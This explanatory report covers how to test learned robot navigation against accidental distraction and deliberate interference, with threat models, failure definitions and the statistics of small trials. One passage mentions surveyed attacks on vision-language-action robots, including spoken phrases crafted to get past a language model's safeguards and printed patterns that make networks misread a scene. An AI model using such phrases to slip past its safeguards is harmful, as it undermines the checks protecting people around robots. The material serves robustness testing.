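# Robustness of learned robot navigation to deliberate confusion and sudden distractions

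## What learned navigation is and what can disturb it

Robot navigation is the task of moving a robot from one place to another using the sensors and computers it carries. Delivery robots, warehouse carriers and self-driving cars all navigate in a repeating cycle. The robot takes a reading of its surroundings with a camera, lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) or both. Software turns the reading into a movement command, often a forward speed and a turning rate. The motors carry out the command, and the robot takes the next reading from its new position. Many designs put a memory between the reading and the command. This memory may be an explicit map or, as *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) describes, a set of numbers inside a neural network.

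Learned navigation is a closed loop, in which each action changes what the robot senses next, so errors can grow or be corrected. The loop's speed matters up to a point. In *NavRL++* (Xu, Jin and Shimada, 2026), a simulated robot's success rate (the share of trials in which it completes its task under the stated rules) was 94% at 50 decisions a second, 93% at 10 and 85% at two.

The calculations throughout this report use an imaginary indoor carrier that follows a person, drives at 1.0 m/s, brakes at 1.5 m/s² and has a latency of 0.3 s. Latency is the delay between an event in the world and the start of the robot's response, so the carrier travels 30 cm before it begins to react. These numbers are plausible. The robot in NAVER LABS Europe's *Foundation Models for Robot Navigation*, an overview of one laboratory's work, drives through real offices at 0.7 m/s. Xu and colleagues allow for delays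 of up to 0.1 s in the policy's inputs and 0.04 s in its outputs, before the motors respond.

### Hand-written, mixed and end-to-end systems

The older way to choose a robot's movements is with hand-written rules. The software builds a map from distance readings while working out the robot's position on it (simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM), and a planner searches the map for a free path. An engineer can inspect the map afterwards to see why the robot turned left, but the robot can hit obstacles that the map leaves out. In a real office, NAVER LABS Europe observed a map-and-plan robot drive into a high chair because its laser could not detect the upper part, while a learned policy got through.

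A learned policy is a function, usually a neural network, trained to turn sensor readings into movement commands. In an end-to-end system, this function handles every step from sensor readings to commands. A mixed system uses hand-written software but gives one job to a learned component. That job may be recognising objects and deciding where to look for them, or choosing the movement itself. In *NavRL++*, for example, conventional software maps the obstacles and a small network chooses the velocity.

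Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, compared the approaches on a real robot. They sent it into six unfamiliar homes to find things like a couch or a toilet, sixty times with each kind of system. The mixed system succeeded in 90% of trials and the one with a hand-written search rule in 80%. The end-to-end policy managed 23%. In simulation the three had scored 81%, 78% and 77%, so the simulator gave no warning. (Even the "classical" robot used a network to recognise objects; only its rule for where to search was fixed.)

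More recent robots show a similar drop. In *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a wheeled robot follow written directions in ten real places, with a hundred runs per system. An end-to-end system with a 61% success rate in simulation reached 22% in the real places and hit something in 51% of its runs there. A mixed system succeeded in 51% of its runs and collided in 7%. But the mixed system also had a panoramic camera and lidar, which the end-to-end system lacked, and Wang and colleagues warn against crediting the architecture alone. Results from NAVER LABS Europe support that warning. It reports near-perfect scores in real buildings in France and Korea for an end-to-end policy that had distance readings but no real-world training. Good distance sensing may explain as much of the gap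 as software design does.

The case for learned navigation is strongest when obstacles move. Xu and colleagues tested their learned policy against hand-written planners in a second simulator, with 100 trials per setting. Among fixed obstacles, two of the planners did about as well as the policy, succeeding in 96–100% of trials while the policy succeeded in 99–100%. Among moving obstacles, the policy succeeded in 81–94% of trials, compared with 57–71% for a planner designed for such obstacles.

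### Three ways of learning

Imitation learning trains a robot to copy an expert. In *ReaDy-Go* (Yoo et al., 2026), a network receives three consecutive camera frames, the previous command and the goal position, and outputs a speed and a turning rate. Training reduces the squared difference between this output and the expert's command. It does not cover places where the expert never went.

Reinforcement learning uses a score in place of an expert. A simulated robot tries movements, a formula rewards or penalises the result of each, and training makes the well-rewarded movements more likely. The aim is to maximise the expected sum of γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ) over all steps t, where R is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In *NavRL++* the reward rises with speed towards the goal and with every step the robot survives, and falls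 when the robot comes close to an obstacle or changes its velocity abruptly. With 1,024 simulated robots running at once, about 200 hours of computing on graphics processors produced more than 80,000 hours of driving experience. The moving obstacles in the simulation changed direction at random and were never aimed at the robot.

The newest approach starts from a vision-language-action model, a large model that takes images and words and outputs robot actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, attribute its appeal to pretraining on web data, which transfers knowledge of words and objects to physical control. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a modest set of demonstrations of the task. This step is again imitation learning and has the same weaknesses. Salimpour and Hazara (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Foundation Models Generalize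 to Mobile Robot Navigation?*, used 1,000 short demonstrations for driving to a named object but only ten, each about ten minutes long, for following a person.

### Why the closed loop matters

Suppose the carrier makes 20 decisions a second, so each one governs 5 cm of travel. If one camera frame is corrupted, the policy may be able to correct the error on the next. But if the carrier holds a heading that is 4° off and nothing corrects it, it drifts 7 cm sideways for every metre it drives. After ten seconds it is 70 cm off its line, which is enough to put a robot 60 cm wide against the wall if it started in the middle of a two-metre corridor.

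Research on automated cars supports the distinction between brief and lasting errors. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car that often failed to detect the vehicle ahead could still avoid hitting it, as long as each gap in detection was short. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) suggests how short the gaps must be. In its highway scenarios, collisions followed in 27.3% of runs in which the vehicle ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 s. The crashes came after the vehicle reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and began braking 0.6 s late on average. At full speed, the carrier would travel another 60 cm in 0.6 s.

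The loop also explains why a good score on single decisions can mislead. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested driving models on junction turns in photorealistic simulators. On a benchmark that judges one plan at a time, starting from positions on or near a human driver's path, four of the models planned 86–95% of turns correctly. When the models had to drive by themselves, the six tested completed 36% of turns on average, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. The researchers then deliberately disturbed the car at the entrance to the junction. Shifting it sideways by 5 cm caused one failure in 176 runs, but rotating it by 4° made three models fail between 18% and 32% of the turns they had otherwise passed. Rotating each plan to cancel the car's heading error, typically by less than 2°, rescued about half of the failed turns.

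The standard explanation is compounding error. As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it, an imitation policy learns from situations that the expert visited. A small mistake takes the robot slightly outside them, where the policy is less reliable and makes a larger mistake, and so on. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that, even in tasks that look benign, the policy's error in use can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. That is a worst case, and a loop that corrects itself will do far better. Still, a policy's average error on recorded data puts no useful limit on how large its error can become over a long run.

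Compounding error is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it meets in use. The NAVER policy is another example. Reinforcement learning alone had produced a policy that relied on the distance scan and ignored the colour camera. The researchers then added training signals that forced it to use the camera. This version still navigated excellently in simulation, but on the real robot its performance dropped to zero, and after a few steps it repeated the same behaviour indefinitely. Simulated distance scans look almost exactly like real ones, but simulated camera images do not, and this version had learned only from simulated images.

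A model's robustness to one kind of change is a poor guide to its robustness to another. In simulation, the best of the models that Salimpour and Hazara fine-tuned kept a success rate above roughly 70% when they changed the scene or the camera's viewpoint, but every model had trouble with target objects absent from the training data. Clean performance, meaning how well the robot does when nobody disturbs it, does not reveal such weaknesses. Kadam and Parsa review evidence of models with near-perfect benchmark scores that fail after small changes to the scene.

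### Where disturbances enter

A disturbance is anything that changes the robot's motion, readings or surroundings in a way the policy did not command or predict. Two software collections for testing reinforcement learning, *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) and *RobustRLlib* (2026), classify disturbances by where they enter the cycle. In *Robust Gymnasium*, they can enter through the observation, the action or the environment. The environment category is too coarse for a robot among people, because a person can get in the way, pass for someone else or give a misleading signal, and each needs its own test.

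| Point of entry | What goes wrong first | Example with the carrier |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's body | The motion differs from the command | A child hangs on to the load |
| Its sensors | Readings are wrong, late or missing | Low sun dazzles the camera |
| The movement of people | The free path closes | A visitor steps out of a doorway |
| The identity of its target | The robot follows the wrong person, or nobody | A colleague in the same jacket crosses in between |
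| The meaning of signs, gestures or speech | The robot acts on a message that nobody meant for it | Someone waves to a friend and the carrier stops |

Disturbances to the body can also come from the robot itself. The NAVER robot has a software bumper, a safety layer that can override the policy and slow or stop the robot near obstacles. The simulator did not include the bumper at first, so the policy struggled on the real robot at doors and narrow passages, where the bumper kept cutting its speed. The robot sometimes turned back. After the developers added the bumper to the simulator, the hesitation largely went away.

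Xu and colleagues tested disturbances one at a time in simulation, on a policy trained without any. Randomly removing moving obstacles from the policy's perception had the largest effect, lowering the success rate by more than 5%. Noise, delays and altered motor response each lowered it by about 1–3%. All the disturbances together lowered it by more than 10%, and by more than 15% in the densest scenes. A robot that passes each test separately can therefore still do noticeably worse on an ordinary day, when several faults occur at once.

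Moving people are harder for a robot to avoid than fixed clutter. Even after further training with all these faults present, the final *NavRL++* policy completed more than 99.8% of simulated runs among fixed obstacles, but between 84% and 92% when 60 to 100 moving obstacles were added. The moving obstacles wandered without reacting to the robot, so they were easier to avoid than a person trying to block it would be.

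A robot that follows someone needs to identify its target. Target loss occurs when the robot no longer has that person in view, and what it does next depends on its memory. Salimpour and Hazara found no clear sign that any of their five models retained or used an object's position after the object left the camera's view. They tested this with stationary objects on a multi-stop route. A person who keeps walking while hidden behind a pillar would be harder to keep track of.

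Learning can let a robot respond to meaning, which opens another way to mislead it. Signs and shouts cannot mislead a robot that only measures distances, because it does not read or listen. A vision-language-action model does take in words, and *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (Wang, Hu and Mu, 2025) surveys attacks that exploit this, including spoken phrases designed to get past a language model's safeguards. The survey also covers printed patterns that make a network misread a scene. These patterns do not fit neatly into the table, but they are more like misleading signs than light that dazzles the camera, because the camera records them accurately and the network misinterprets them.

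### Accident, play and hostile intent

People can disturb a robot in the same way for different reasons. Someone may step in front of the carrier because they are reading a message, because it is fun to watch it stop, or because they want it to drop its load. Many disturbances are unintentional. A distractor is a person, object, movement or sound that is irrelevant to the task but can draw the policy away from it. A passer-by can be a distractor without knowing it, for example because of the jacket they are wearing. An adversary is a person or program that chooses disturbances in order to make the robot fail. Play falls between the two. Children who have found out that the carrier stops for a raised hand will raise their hands again and try other things, without particularly wanting to do damage.

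The same physical disturbance is more likely to make a robot fail when someone causes it deliberately. Accidents happen at random moments and from random sides, but people who play with a robot repeatedly find its weak spots by trial and error, and a hostile person can look for them and exploit them at the worst moment. The turning experiments of Gao and colleagues give a rough estimate of the difference. One of their models failed 14 of 44 turns when they rotated the car 4° towards the outside of the bend, and none of the 44 when they rotated it towards the inside. Someone who didn't know the car's weak side would choose it about half the time and cause a failure in about 16% of turns, while someone who knew it would cause one in 32%. A tester therefore has to decide whether to choose disturbances at random or target known weak spots.

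## Deciding who the tester plays and what counts as failure

A threat model is a statement of what the adversary wants, knows and can do. Writing one before the first trial settles whether the tester plays a distracted visitor, a bored teenager or a saboteur, and therefore whether to disturb the robot at random or target its weak side. It also determines how to interpret the attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the adversary causes the failure it sought. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, warns against comparing these rates across threat models or aims. A 30% success rate is far more alarming when the adversary is a stranger waving their arms than when it is an engineer who has the robot's source code.

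### Writing the threat model

An adversary may want the robot to hit something, take the wrong route, follow the wrong person or stand still. The tester has to pick one of these aims, because the same act can achieve one and fail at another. A visitor who makes the carrier brake by stepping in front of it causes a standstill but no collision. Attacks run by computer often have a vaguer aim. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the attacker adds small changes to the policy's readings to make the policy's total reward as low as possible. A low reward could come from a crash or just a slow trip, so the tester of a navigation system needs to name a specific failure.

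Knowledge ranges from none to full access to the policy's structure and parameters, which researchers call white-box access. A black-box attacker cannot look inside but can learn from how the system behaves, or train a substitute policy to practise on. A visitor who has stepped in front of the carrier three times to see what happens is already a black-box attacker of a modest kind. In *Safety of Embodied Navigation*, Wang and colleagues list 16 representative attacks, of which seven assume white-box access. They attribute 12 to a user of the system alone, and only four to attackers who might be third parties. For a robot in a public corridor, third parties are most of the people it meets. (The labels are loose, though: the survey lists clothing with misleading patterns as a user's attack, and any passer-by could wear it.)

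A tester's familiarity with the robot can also hide its failures. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) relays reports of robots that had a good record around their developers but collided with visitors, probably because the developers had unconsciously learned to keep out of the way. If the threat model describes someone who has never seen the robot, a member of the robot's team is the wrong person to play that role.

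The adversary's means need a list of what it cannot do as well as what it can. *EnvTrap* (2026) gives a good model for this. Its adversary may look at a room and rearrange the objects in it before the robot starts, but may not bring in new objects, change the robot's instructions, tamper with its sensors or touch its software. A threat model for the carrier could look like this:

| Part | Entry |
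|---|---|
| Person | A bored visitor in a two-metre-wide office corridor |
| Aim | Make the carrier stand still; in separate trials, make it follow the visitor |
| Knowledge | Has watched the carrier for ten minutes; knows nothing of its software |
| Can | Walk or jog at up to 2 m/s, stop, turn, raise a hand, wear the same jacket as the person the carrier follows |
| Cannot | Touch the carrier or its load, bring a friend, use lights or printed patterns, speak to it |
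| Attempts | Ten, of one minute each, with a change of tactics allowed in between |
| Comparison | Ten runs in which the visitor walks past without interfering |

The ban on speech excludes false spoken warnings because they call for a different adversary. The comparison runs follow another rule from *EnvTrap*, which counts an attack as successful only if the robot behaved safely in the same scene before the adversary changed it. A tester can replay a scene exactly in a simulator but not in a real corridor, and so has to compare failure rates there. If the carrier loses its person in two of the ten quiet runs and in five of the ten disturbed ones, the tester can attribute about three of the losses to the visitor.

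A trial that no policy could have passed is not a useful test of the policy. *SPHINX* (2026), a method for generating driving scenarios, leaves out those in which the car would collide whatever it did. For the carrier, a trial should count if contact was still avoidable when the robot chose its speed. At full speed the carrier needs 30 cm to react and 33 cm to brake, so it cannot stop for a visitor who steps out half a metre ahead. That trial should still count, because at half speed the carrier stops within 23 cm, and a policy that slows down near doorways would have stopped in time.

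### How extreme the disturbance should be

Researchers disagree about how far the tester should depart from ordinary behaviour. A program that searches for the worst disturbance will often find movements that no person would make, such as a pedestrian chasing a car. But a tester who sticks to ordinary behaviour may never see important failures. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) states that robustness to random corruption is not evidence of robustness to an adversary that adapts.

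An experiment at the University of Leeds shows the drawbacks of both choices. In *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model*, Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026) simulated a car approaching a zebra crossing and tuned the distance at which it starts an emergency stop, separately for three sets of pedestrians. The first set was exaggerated jaywalkers who dash out, freeze in mid-road or turn back. The second was a random sample from a model of how people decide to cross. The third was the eight dangerous near misses that the same model produced when a search chose the timing. The researchers then tested each version of the car on the same 100 human-like pedestrians. They called an encounter unsafe if the car and pedestrian passed the point where their paths crossed less than 1.5 s apart.

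| Pedestrians used for tuning | Smallest time gap | Runs with sudden braking | Average time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (default setting) | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Exaggerated jaywalkers | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |
| Human-like, random timing | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Human-like, dangerous timing | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |

Tuning the car against jaywalkers made it safe but jumpy, and tuning it on a random sample left some encounters unsafe. The version tuned on problem cases found by searching within human behaviour did best, although the comparison favours it because the 100 test cases included the eight used to tune it.

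Strange behaviour can also be realistic. *RCG* (2025), another scenario generator, does not penalise simulated drivers for leaving the road, because drivers in real crashes often do. Failures found by a search can also happen to real vehicles. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes two generated scenarios that were rebuilt on a closed road and run 15 times each with a real automated vehicle. In 11 runs of one scenario, the vehicle reacted too late to a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstruction, and in nine runs of the other it failed to avoid a scooter.

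### The natural-adversarial frontier

*Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) proposes measuring a robot at every level of severity instead of just one. The method, RIGID, is for assistive robot arms. In the simulated task, an arm mounted on a chair scratches an itch for the seated person, and only that person knows which of two spots itches.

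The method starts with a score for how natural a human motion is. He and colleagues recorded 40 examples of a simulated person working normally with the robot, ten minutes in all. A neural network called a discriminator learns to distinguish these examples from the motions of an adversarial person. The more often it misclassifies the adversary's motions as recorded examples, the higher their naturalness score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

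Reinforcement learning then trains the adversarial person to maximise

−R − λD

where R is the reward that the robot earns with this person, D measures how far the person's motions depart from the examples, and λ sets the price of departing. With λ at zero, the adversary does whatever harms the task most. With a very large λ, it behaves like the examples and the robot does well. The discriminator and the adversary train in alternation, so the score keeps up as the adversary finds new motions.

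Each value of λ gives one adversary, so the search is repeated with different values. For each frontier, He and colleagues trained 54 adversaries in three rounds of 18. After each round, the method tries new values of λ where naturalness jumped the most, because the adversary's behaviour tends to change abruptly as λ varies. Each adversary is plotted with naturalness on the horizontal axis and harm (the robot's lost reward, rescaled from 0 to 1) on the vertical. The outermost points form the frontier. For any point on it, the search found no other adversary that was more natural and at least as harmful.

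The area under the frontier summarizes the curve in one number, and a smaller area means a more robust robot. But robots with the same area can fail in different situations. A robot that fails completely against every motion with a naturalness below 0.5 and works perfectly above that has an area of 0.5. So does a robot that suffers a harm of 0.5 at every level of naturalness, but only this second robot has trouble with people who behave normally. He et al. advise looking at the full curve too.

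Their first robots succeeded in nearly 100% of runs with the simulated person they had trained with, but the search still found many failures at naturalness scores between 0.4 and 0.8. To compare the frontier with real people, the researchers had eight novices use two of the policies in virtual reality, and one researcher tried to make the robot fail. All their behaviour fell below the frontier, meaning that the search had found equally natural behaviour that was more harmful. The researcher also found the policy with the larger area easier to break. Stretching out an arm was enough to set the robot rotating. Fifteen other novices saw little difference in naturalness between users' motions and motions from the search with similar scores.

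These checks are encouraging but small. Nine people cannot establish that the frontier encloses every failure, and two policies cannot establish that the area ranks robots correctly. The comparison of training methods is less tidy as well. Standard training gave an area of 0.630 and a 100% success rate with a normal partner. Training with several different simulated people lowered the area to 0.584 but also lowered success to 83%. A third method, PALM, which learns to infer what kind of person it is helping, reached 95% with an area of 0.668. He and colleagues write that both alternatives improved robustness, but by their own measure PALM made it worse. (Retraining on the motions that the search had found brought the area down to 0.473 and kept success at 100%.)

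Much of this carries over to navigation. The examples would be recordings of people walking through the building, and the reward would reflect the robot's progress and any contact. The search needs no access to the policy's internals, but it has to run the policy for a long time. At the speed of the scratching task, each adversary trained on the equivalent of 24 hours of interaction, so a single curve took 54 days of simulated time. Real visitors cannot supply that much interaction, so a frontier for the carrier would come from simulation, and volunteers could check it at a few points.

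The discriminator is a bigger obstacle because it scores each moment separately, and a pedestrian who reverses direction every half-second looks normal at almost every moment. A version for navigation would have to score whole sequences, which He and colleagues expect to make training harder. The examples are also harder to choose. The seated person wants the robot to succeed, whereas passers-by have their own goals, walk in groups and move differently in a school and a hospital. *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (2026) points out that even a motion close to a good recording can look unnatural. In live trials, having a volunteer perform the disturbance can confirm that it is physically possible for a person.

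Someone who is trying to cause trouble also cares little about moving naturally. A child who lunges at the carrier moves unlike any office worker in the recordings, but is quite likely to turn up. The threat model helps with the dispute over severity here. The natural end of the curve matters most for accidents, while for play and sabotage the tester should accept anything that the adversary's list of means allows.

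### Failures that two observers would score alike

Terms like "collision" have no fixed meaning in this field. *FLUX* (2026) counts a collision whenever the robot comes within 45 cm of a person. *Deep Local Trajectory Replanning and Control for Robot Navigation* (2019) sets the limit at 50 cm. In *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* (2026), a robot has a "close call" if it touches something while moving or comes within 10 cm. Passing someone at 40 cm is therefore a collision under the first two definitions but not even a close call under the third.

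It matters just as much which points the observer measures between. Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026, *TASC*) built a service-robot simulator in which the robot and a pedestrian touch when their centres are 65 cm apart. A limit of 45 cm between centres would be meaningless there because the two would already be touching, while 45 cm between surfaces is a comfortable gap. Francis and colleagues recommend reporting every threshold along with the result, and they mark which of their standard measures need one.

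Two observers applying the following rules to the carrier would have little to disagree about. Another site could reasonably choose different numbers.

| Failure | Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Any part of the carrier or its load touches a person or object; note whether the carrier was moving | Video, bumper sensor |
| Near miss | No contact, but less than 10 cm between surfaces while the carrier moves | Overhead camera |
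| Unwanted change of mode | The carrier switches between following, waiting and driving alone without a command from its assigned person or a written rule that requires the switch | Software log |
| Wrong person | The carrier drives more than 1 m while following anyone else | Log and video |
| Standstill | Speed below 0.05 m/s for more than 10 s, whatever the reason | Wheel sensors |

The ten-second limit is deliberately generous so that the carrier can wait for someone to cross. *FLUX* ends a run as "stuck" if the robot moves less than 10 cm in over 2 s, which would count that wait as a failure. The log should still record all stopped time so that readers can apply a different limit.

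The near-miss count also has to cover all runs, including those that end in a crash. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) computes its distance and comfort measures from successful runs only, because runs that end in a crash are often short and the short ones distort the averages. That is sensible for comfort, but for safety it would discard the near misses that came before a crash.

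Even clear rules can conflict. A person 50 cm wide who stands in the middle of the two-metre corridor leaves 75 cm on either side. The carrier is 60 cm wide, so it will come within 10 cm of the person or the wall if it squeezes through, and it will break the standstill rule if it waits, so the tester has to say in advance which failure is worse.

### Avoiding harm and finishing the job

A delivery robot that stops whenever it detects a person, and stays put until the person leaves, would cause no collisions in a busy office but would deliver almost nothing. Roboticists call a milder version of this the freezing robot problem. In a dense crowd, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot halts or makes pointless manoeuvres. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) argues that the trouble starts well before the robot halts. It cites one study in which performance became three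 times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which robots froze completely only at 0.55. A test that counts only complete standstills would miss the slow, hesitant driving that comes before them.

Success rates can hide collisions. In the robot-arm experiments of *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a collision did not end the run, so a policy could hit obstacles in 80% of runs and still reach its goal nearly every time. In *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*, Bae, Han and colleagues (2026) address this by dividing the rate of collision-free successes by the rate of all successes. But on that ratio alone, a robot that completed only one task in a hundred would get a perfect score if it hit nothing during that task. A tester needs the number of completed and uncompleted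 runs, each split by whether the robot hit anything.

Stopping does not always prevent contact. In simulation, the policy of Malmir and colleagues ran out of time in fewer than 0.5% of runs but collided with a pedestrian in 17.4% when ten were present. Its training had penalized a timeout as heavily as a collision, which did little to encourage waiting. Adding a rule that stopped the robot whenever the estimated time to a collision fell below 2 s raised collisions to 30.9% and timeouts to 14.0%, because the simulated pedestrians walked into the stationary robot. They steered to avoid it but never slowed down, so real people would probably do better, and Malmir and colleagues regard a temporary stop as the safer failure among real people. The result is still a good reason to record contact with a stopped robot separately, as *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* does.

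A stationary robot can also do harm without touching anyone. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates a robot in a narrow hospital corridor with emergency stretchers coming towards it. The robot blocks them if it stops, and they catch up with it if it retreats along the corridor. It has to enter a side room and come out once they have passed, which it managed in 86 of 100 cases.

The attack success rate against the carrier that always stops therefore depends on the aim the threat model gives the visitor. The rate is 0% if the visitor wants the carrier to drive into someone and 100% if the visitor wants it to stand still.

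## Planning the trials and reading their numbers

Suppose the carrier passes a visitor ten times and never touches them. The observed contact rate is 0%, but a robot that touches someone in one run out of ten on average would still complete ten runs without contact about 35% of the time. The number of runs a tester needs depends on the claim they have to support, and it affects the rest of the plan, including how much of the testing has to happen in simulation.

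### How many runs a claim needs

If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n runs in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value is the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. For ten runs, the limit is 1 − 0.741, or about 26%.

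To plan a trial, the tester solves the same equation for n, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For a limit of 1%, n is 298.07, so the trial needs 299 runs. Once n is above about 20, 3/n approximates the limit well. The hours in the table assume six minutes a run, about the time Kadian, Truong and colleagues needed in *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) for a small robot driving around a laboratory.

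| Runs, all without failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Time at six minutes a run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1 hour |
| 20 | 14% | 2 hours |
| 59 | 5% | 6 hours |
| 299 | 1% | 30 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 300 hours |

If the robot fails once during the trial, the tester needs 473 runs instead of 299 to show a failure rate below 1%. If the developers respond to the failure by changing the policy, the count restarts at zero, because the earlier runs tested a different policy. The 1% limit also applies only to the mix of situations in the trial, so 299 failure-free runs past polite adults don't show how often the robot would fail when a child lunges.

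### Telling two policies apart

Small trials are even weaker at comparing policies. Suppose one policy succeeds in nine runs out of ten and another in seven. Given four failures in total, Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would divide them at least this unevenly between the two groups of ten. There are 4,845 ways to place four failures among 20 runs. In 2,025 of them each policy gets two failures, and the other 2,820 are at least as uneven as the observed result. The p-value is 2,820/4,845, or 0.58, so the trial provides almost no evidence that the policies differ. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 90% and 70%, the tester needs roughly 60 to 70 runs with each policy.

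The threat model's example has two losses in ten quiet runs and five in ten disturbed ones. The same test gives a p-value of 0.35, so the three extra losses could easily be due to chance rather than the visitor.

Ten runs per policy can reveal a large difference. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EIDA*, recorded how a real four-legged robot moves in response to velocity commands, built those responses into a simulator and trained a navigation policy there. They then compared it on the real robot with a policy trained on the simulator's standard motion model. In a curved passage, the standard policy collided in nine of ten runs and the new one in none (p about 0.0001). Among separate clusters of obstacles, the standard policy collided in seven runs and the new one in none (p about 0.003).

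So the new policy is better in those two scenes. Its safety is much less certain, because ten runs without a failure in a scene still leave an upper limit of 26% on the failure rate there. The obstacles also stood still. Qian and colleagues show the robot avoiding a pedestrian who suddenly blocks its path, but only in a separate demonstration without a failure count. The p-values also compare particular trained networks, while a developer may want to compare training methods. When the researchers trained the standard policy three times for a wheeled robot in simulation, the success rates had a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points.

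### Pairs, random order and blinding

Pairing each disturbed run with a clean one gives more information from the same number of runs. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) paired runs of simulated robot arms on 8,000 tasks. The arm performed each task once undisturbed, then in a second run repeated exactly the same actions up to a certain moment, when an object moved, the camera shifted or something else changed. One policy's success rate fell 13.4 points, from 80.3% to 66.9%. Comparing the runs in each pair also shows that 1,336 tasks succeeded only without the change and 264 succeeded only with it.

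McNemar's test, which Zhang and colleagues used, counts only the pairs whose two runs ended differently. It gives the probability, p, of a split at least that uneven if a coin toss had decided each of those pairs. If the carrier fails only in the disturbed run in five pairs, and only in the clean run in none, p is 0.06. With six such pairs, it is 0.03. A benchmark for person-following robots, covered later, also pairs its runs. In a real corridor the two runs of a pair can't be identical, but they can share the volunteer, the route, the time of day and the battery charge.

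The order within each pair should be random. Otherwise a fading battery, evening light or a tired volunteer may worsen the results of whichever condition usually comes second. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), a comparison of robot-arm policies, describes a good procedure. The experimenters run every policy from one starting arrangement, in random order, before moving to the next arrangement, and the operator does not know which policy is running.

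Blinding is harder when the operator also creates the disturbance. A volunteer who steps in front of the carrier knows that the run is a disturbed one, but need not know which policy is in use. Someone who expects the old policy to fail may step out slightly later or stand closer, so a colleague can randomise the order of the runs and load the software. The people who score the videos should not know the policy either, though they may recognise one from its jerky driving. Qian and colleagues checked their outcomes by manual review and do not mention blinding. Biased scoring is unlikely to explain nine collisions against none, but it could easily turn eight successes into nine.

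Blinding can also protect a comparison between simulation and reality. For *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026), an evaluator who had not seen the simulated results scored 250 real runs of four versions of a robot-arm policy.

### Runs that are not independent

The formula (1 − p)ⁿ assumes that the runs are independent. Ten runs with one volunteer in one corridor are closer to one run repeated ten times. The volunteer has a habitual walking speed and a favourite side, and gets used to the robot. The corridor has one kind of floor and perhaps one glass door that the laser can't detect. If the robot copes with this combination once, it will probably cope again, so the tenth clean run adds much less evidence than the first.

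A formula from survey statistics gives a rough estimate of the loss. When runs come in groups of m, and ρ measures how alike the runs within a group are (from 0 to 1), n runs are worth about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If six volunteers do ten runs each and ρ is 0.3, the 60 runs are worth about 16 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate after no failures rises from 5% to 17%. Testers cannot estimate ρ from a trial without failures, so a cautious tester may count the six volunteers instead of the 60 runs, which raises the limit to 39%.

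*HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) describes a simulated factory in which a robot does one job after another without a reset, so each job inherits the state the previous one left behind. The paper recommends treating the whole run as the statistical unit or modelling the dependence explicitly, and warns that the usual corrections for grouped data can be unreliable when there are few groups. For the carrier, 30 volunteers doing two runs each would give the tester far more information than two volunteers doing 30 each.

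### Scripts, improvisation and severity

A script fixes where the volunteer starts, when they step out and how fast they walk, so other testers can repeat the trial and every policy faces the same behavior. A volunteer who is free to change tactics is more like the bored visitor in the threat model and may find weaknesses that nobody thought to script. But improvised runs are a poor basis for estimating a failure rate. Suppose a volunteer tries ten tactics five times each, and the carrier's true failure rate is 10% against all of them. There is a 57% chance that at least one tactic will cause two or more failures, and so appear to work at least 40% of the time.

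Testers can treat an improvised session as a search for tactics that make the robot fail. They then write down the most promising tactic as a script and measure it in new runs, leaving the original runs out of the count. To measure how well improvisation itself works, they can count volunteers, for example how many of 20 people made the robot fail at least once in ten attempts each.

Each script also needs several levels of severity, preferably in physical units. "The visitor steps out 1.5 m ahead" means the same in every laboratory, unlike "moderate obstruction". Results from a single level can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues used two fixed settings for each kind of change. For every policy they tested, success rates at the two settings differed by 12 or more points on at least one kind of change, and for one policy the difference reached 36.

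### Stopping early

Checking the results after every few runs and stopping once the difference becomes significant raises the risk of a false positive, because each check is another chance for a random difference to cross the threshold. With five equally spaced checks at a 5% threshold, the risk is about 14%. Adding runs because the first batch was inconclusive causes the same problem.

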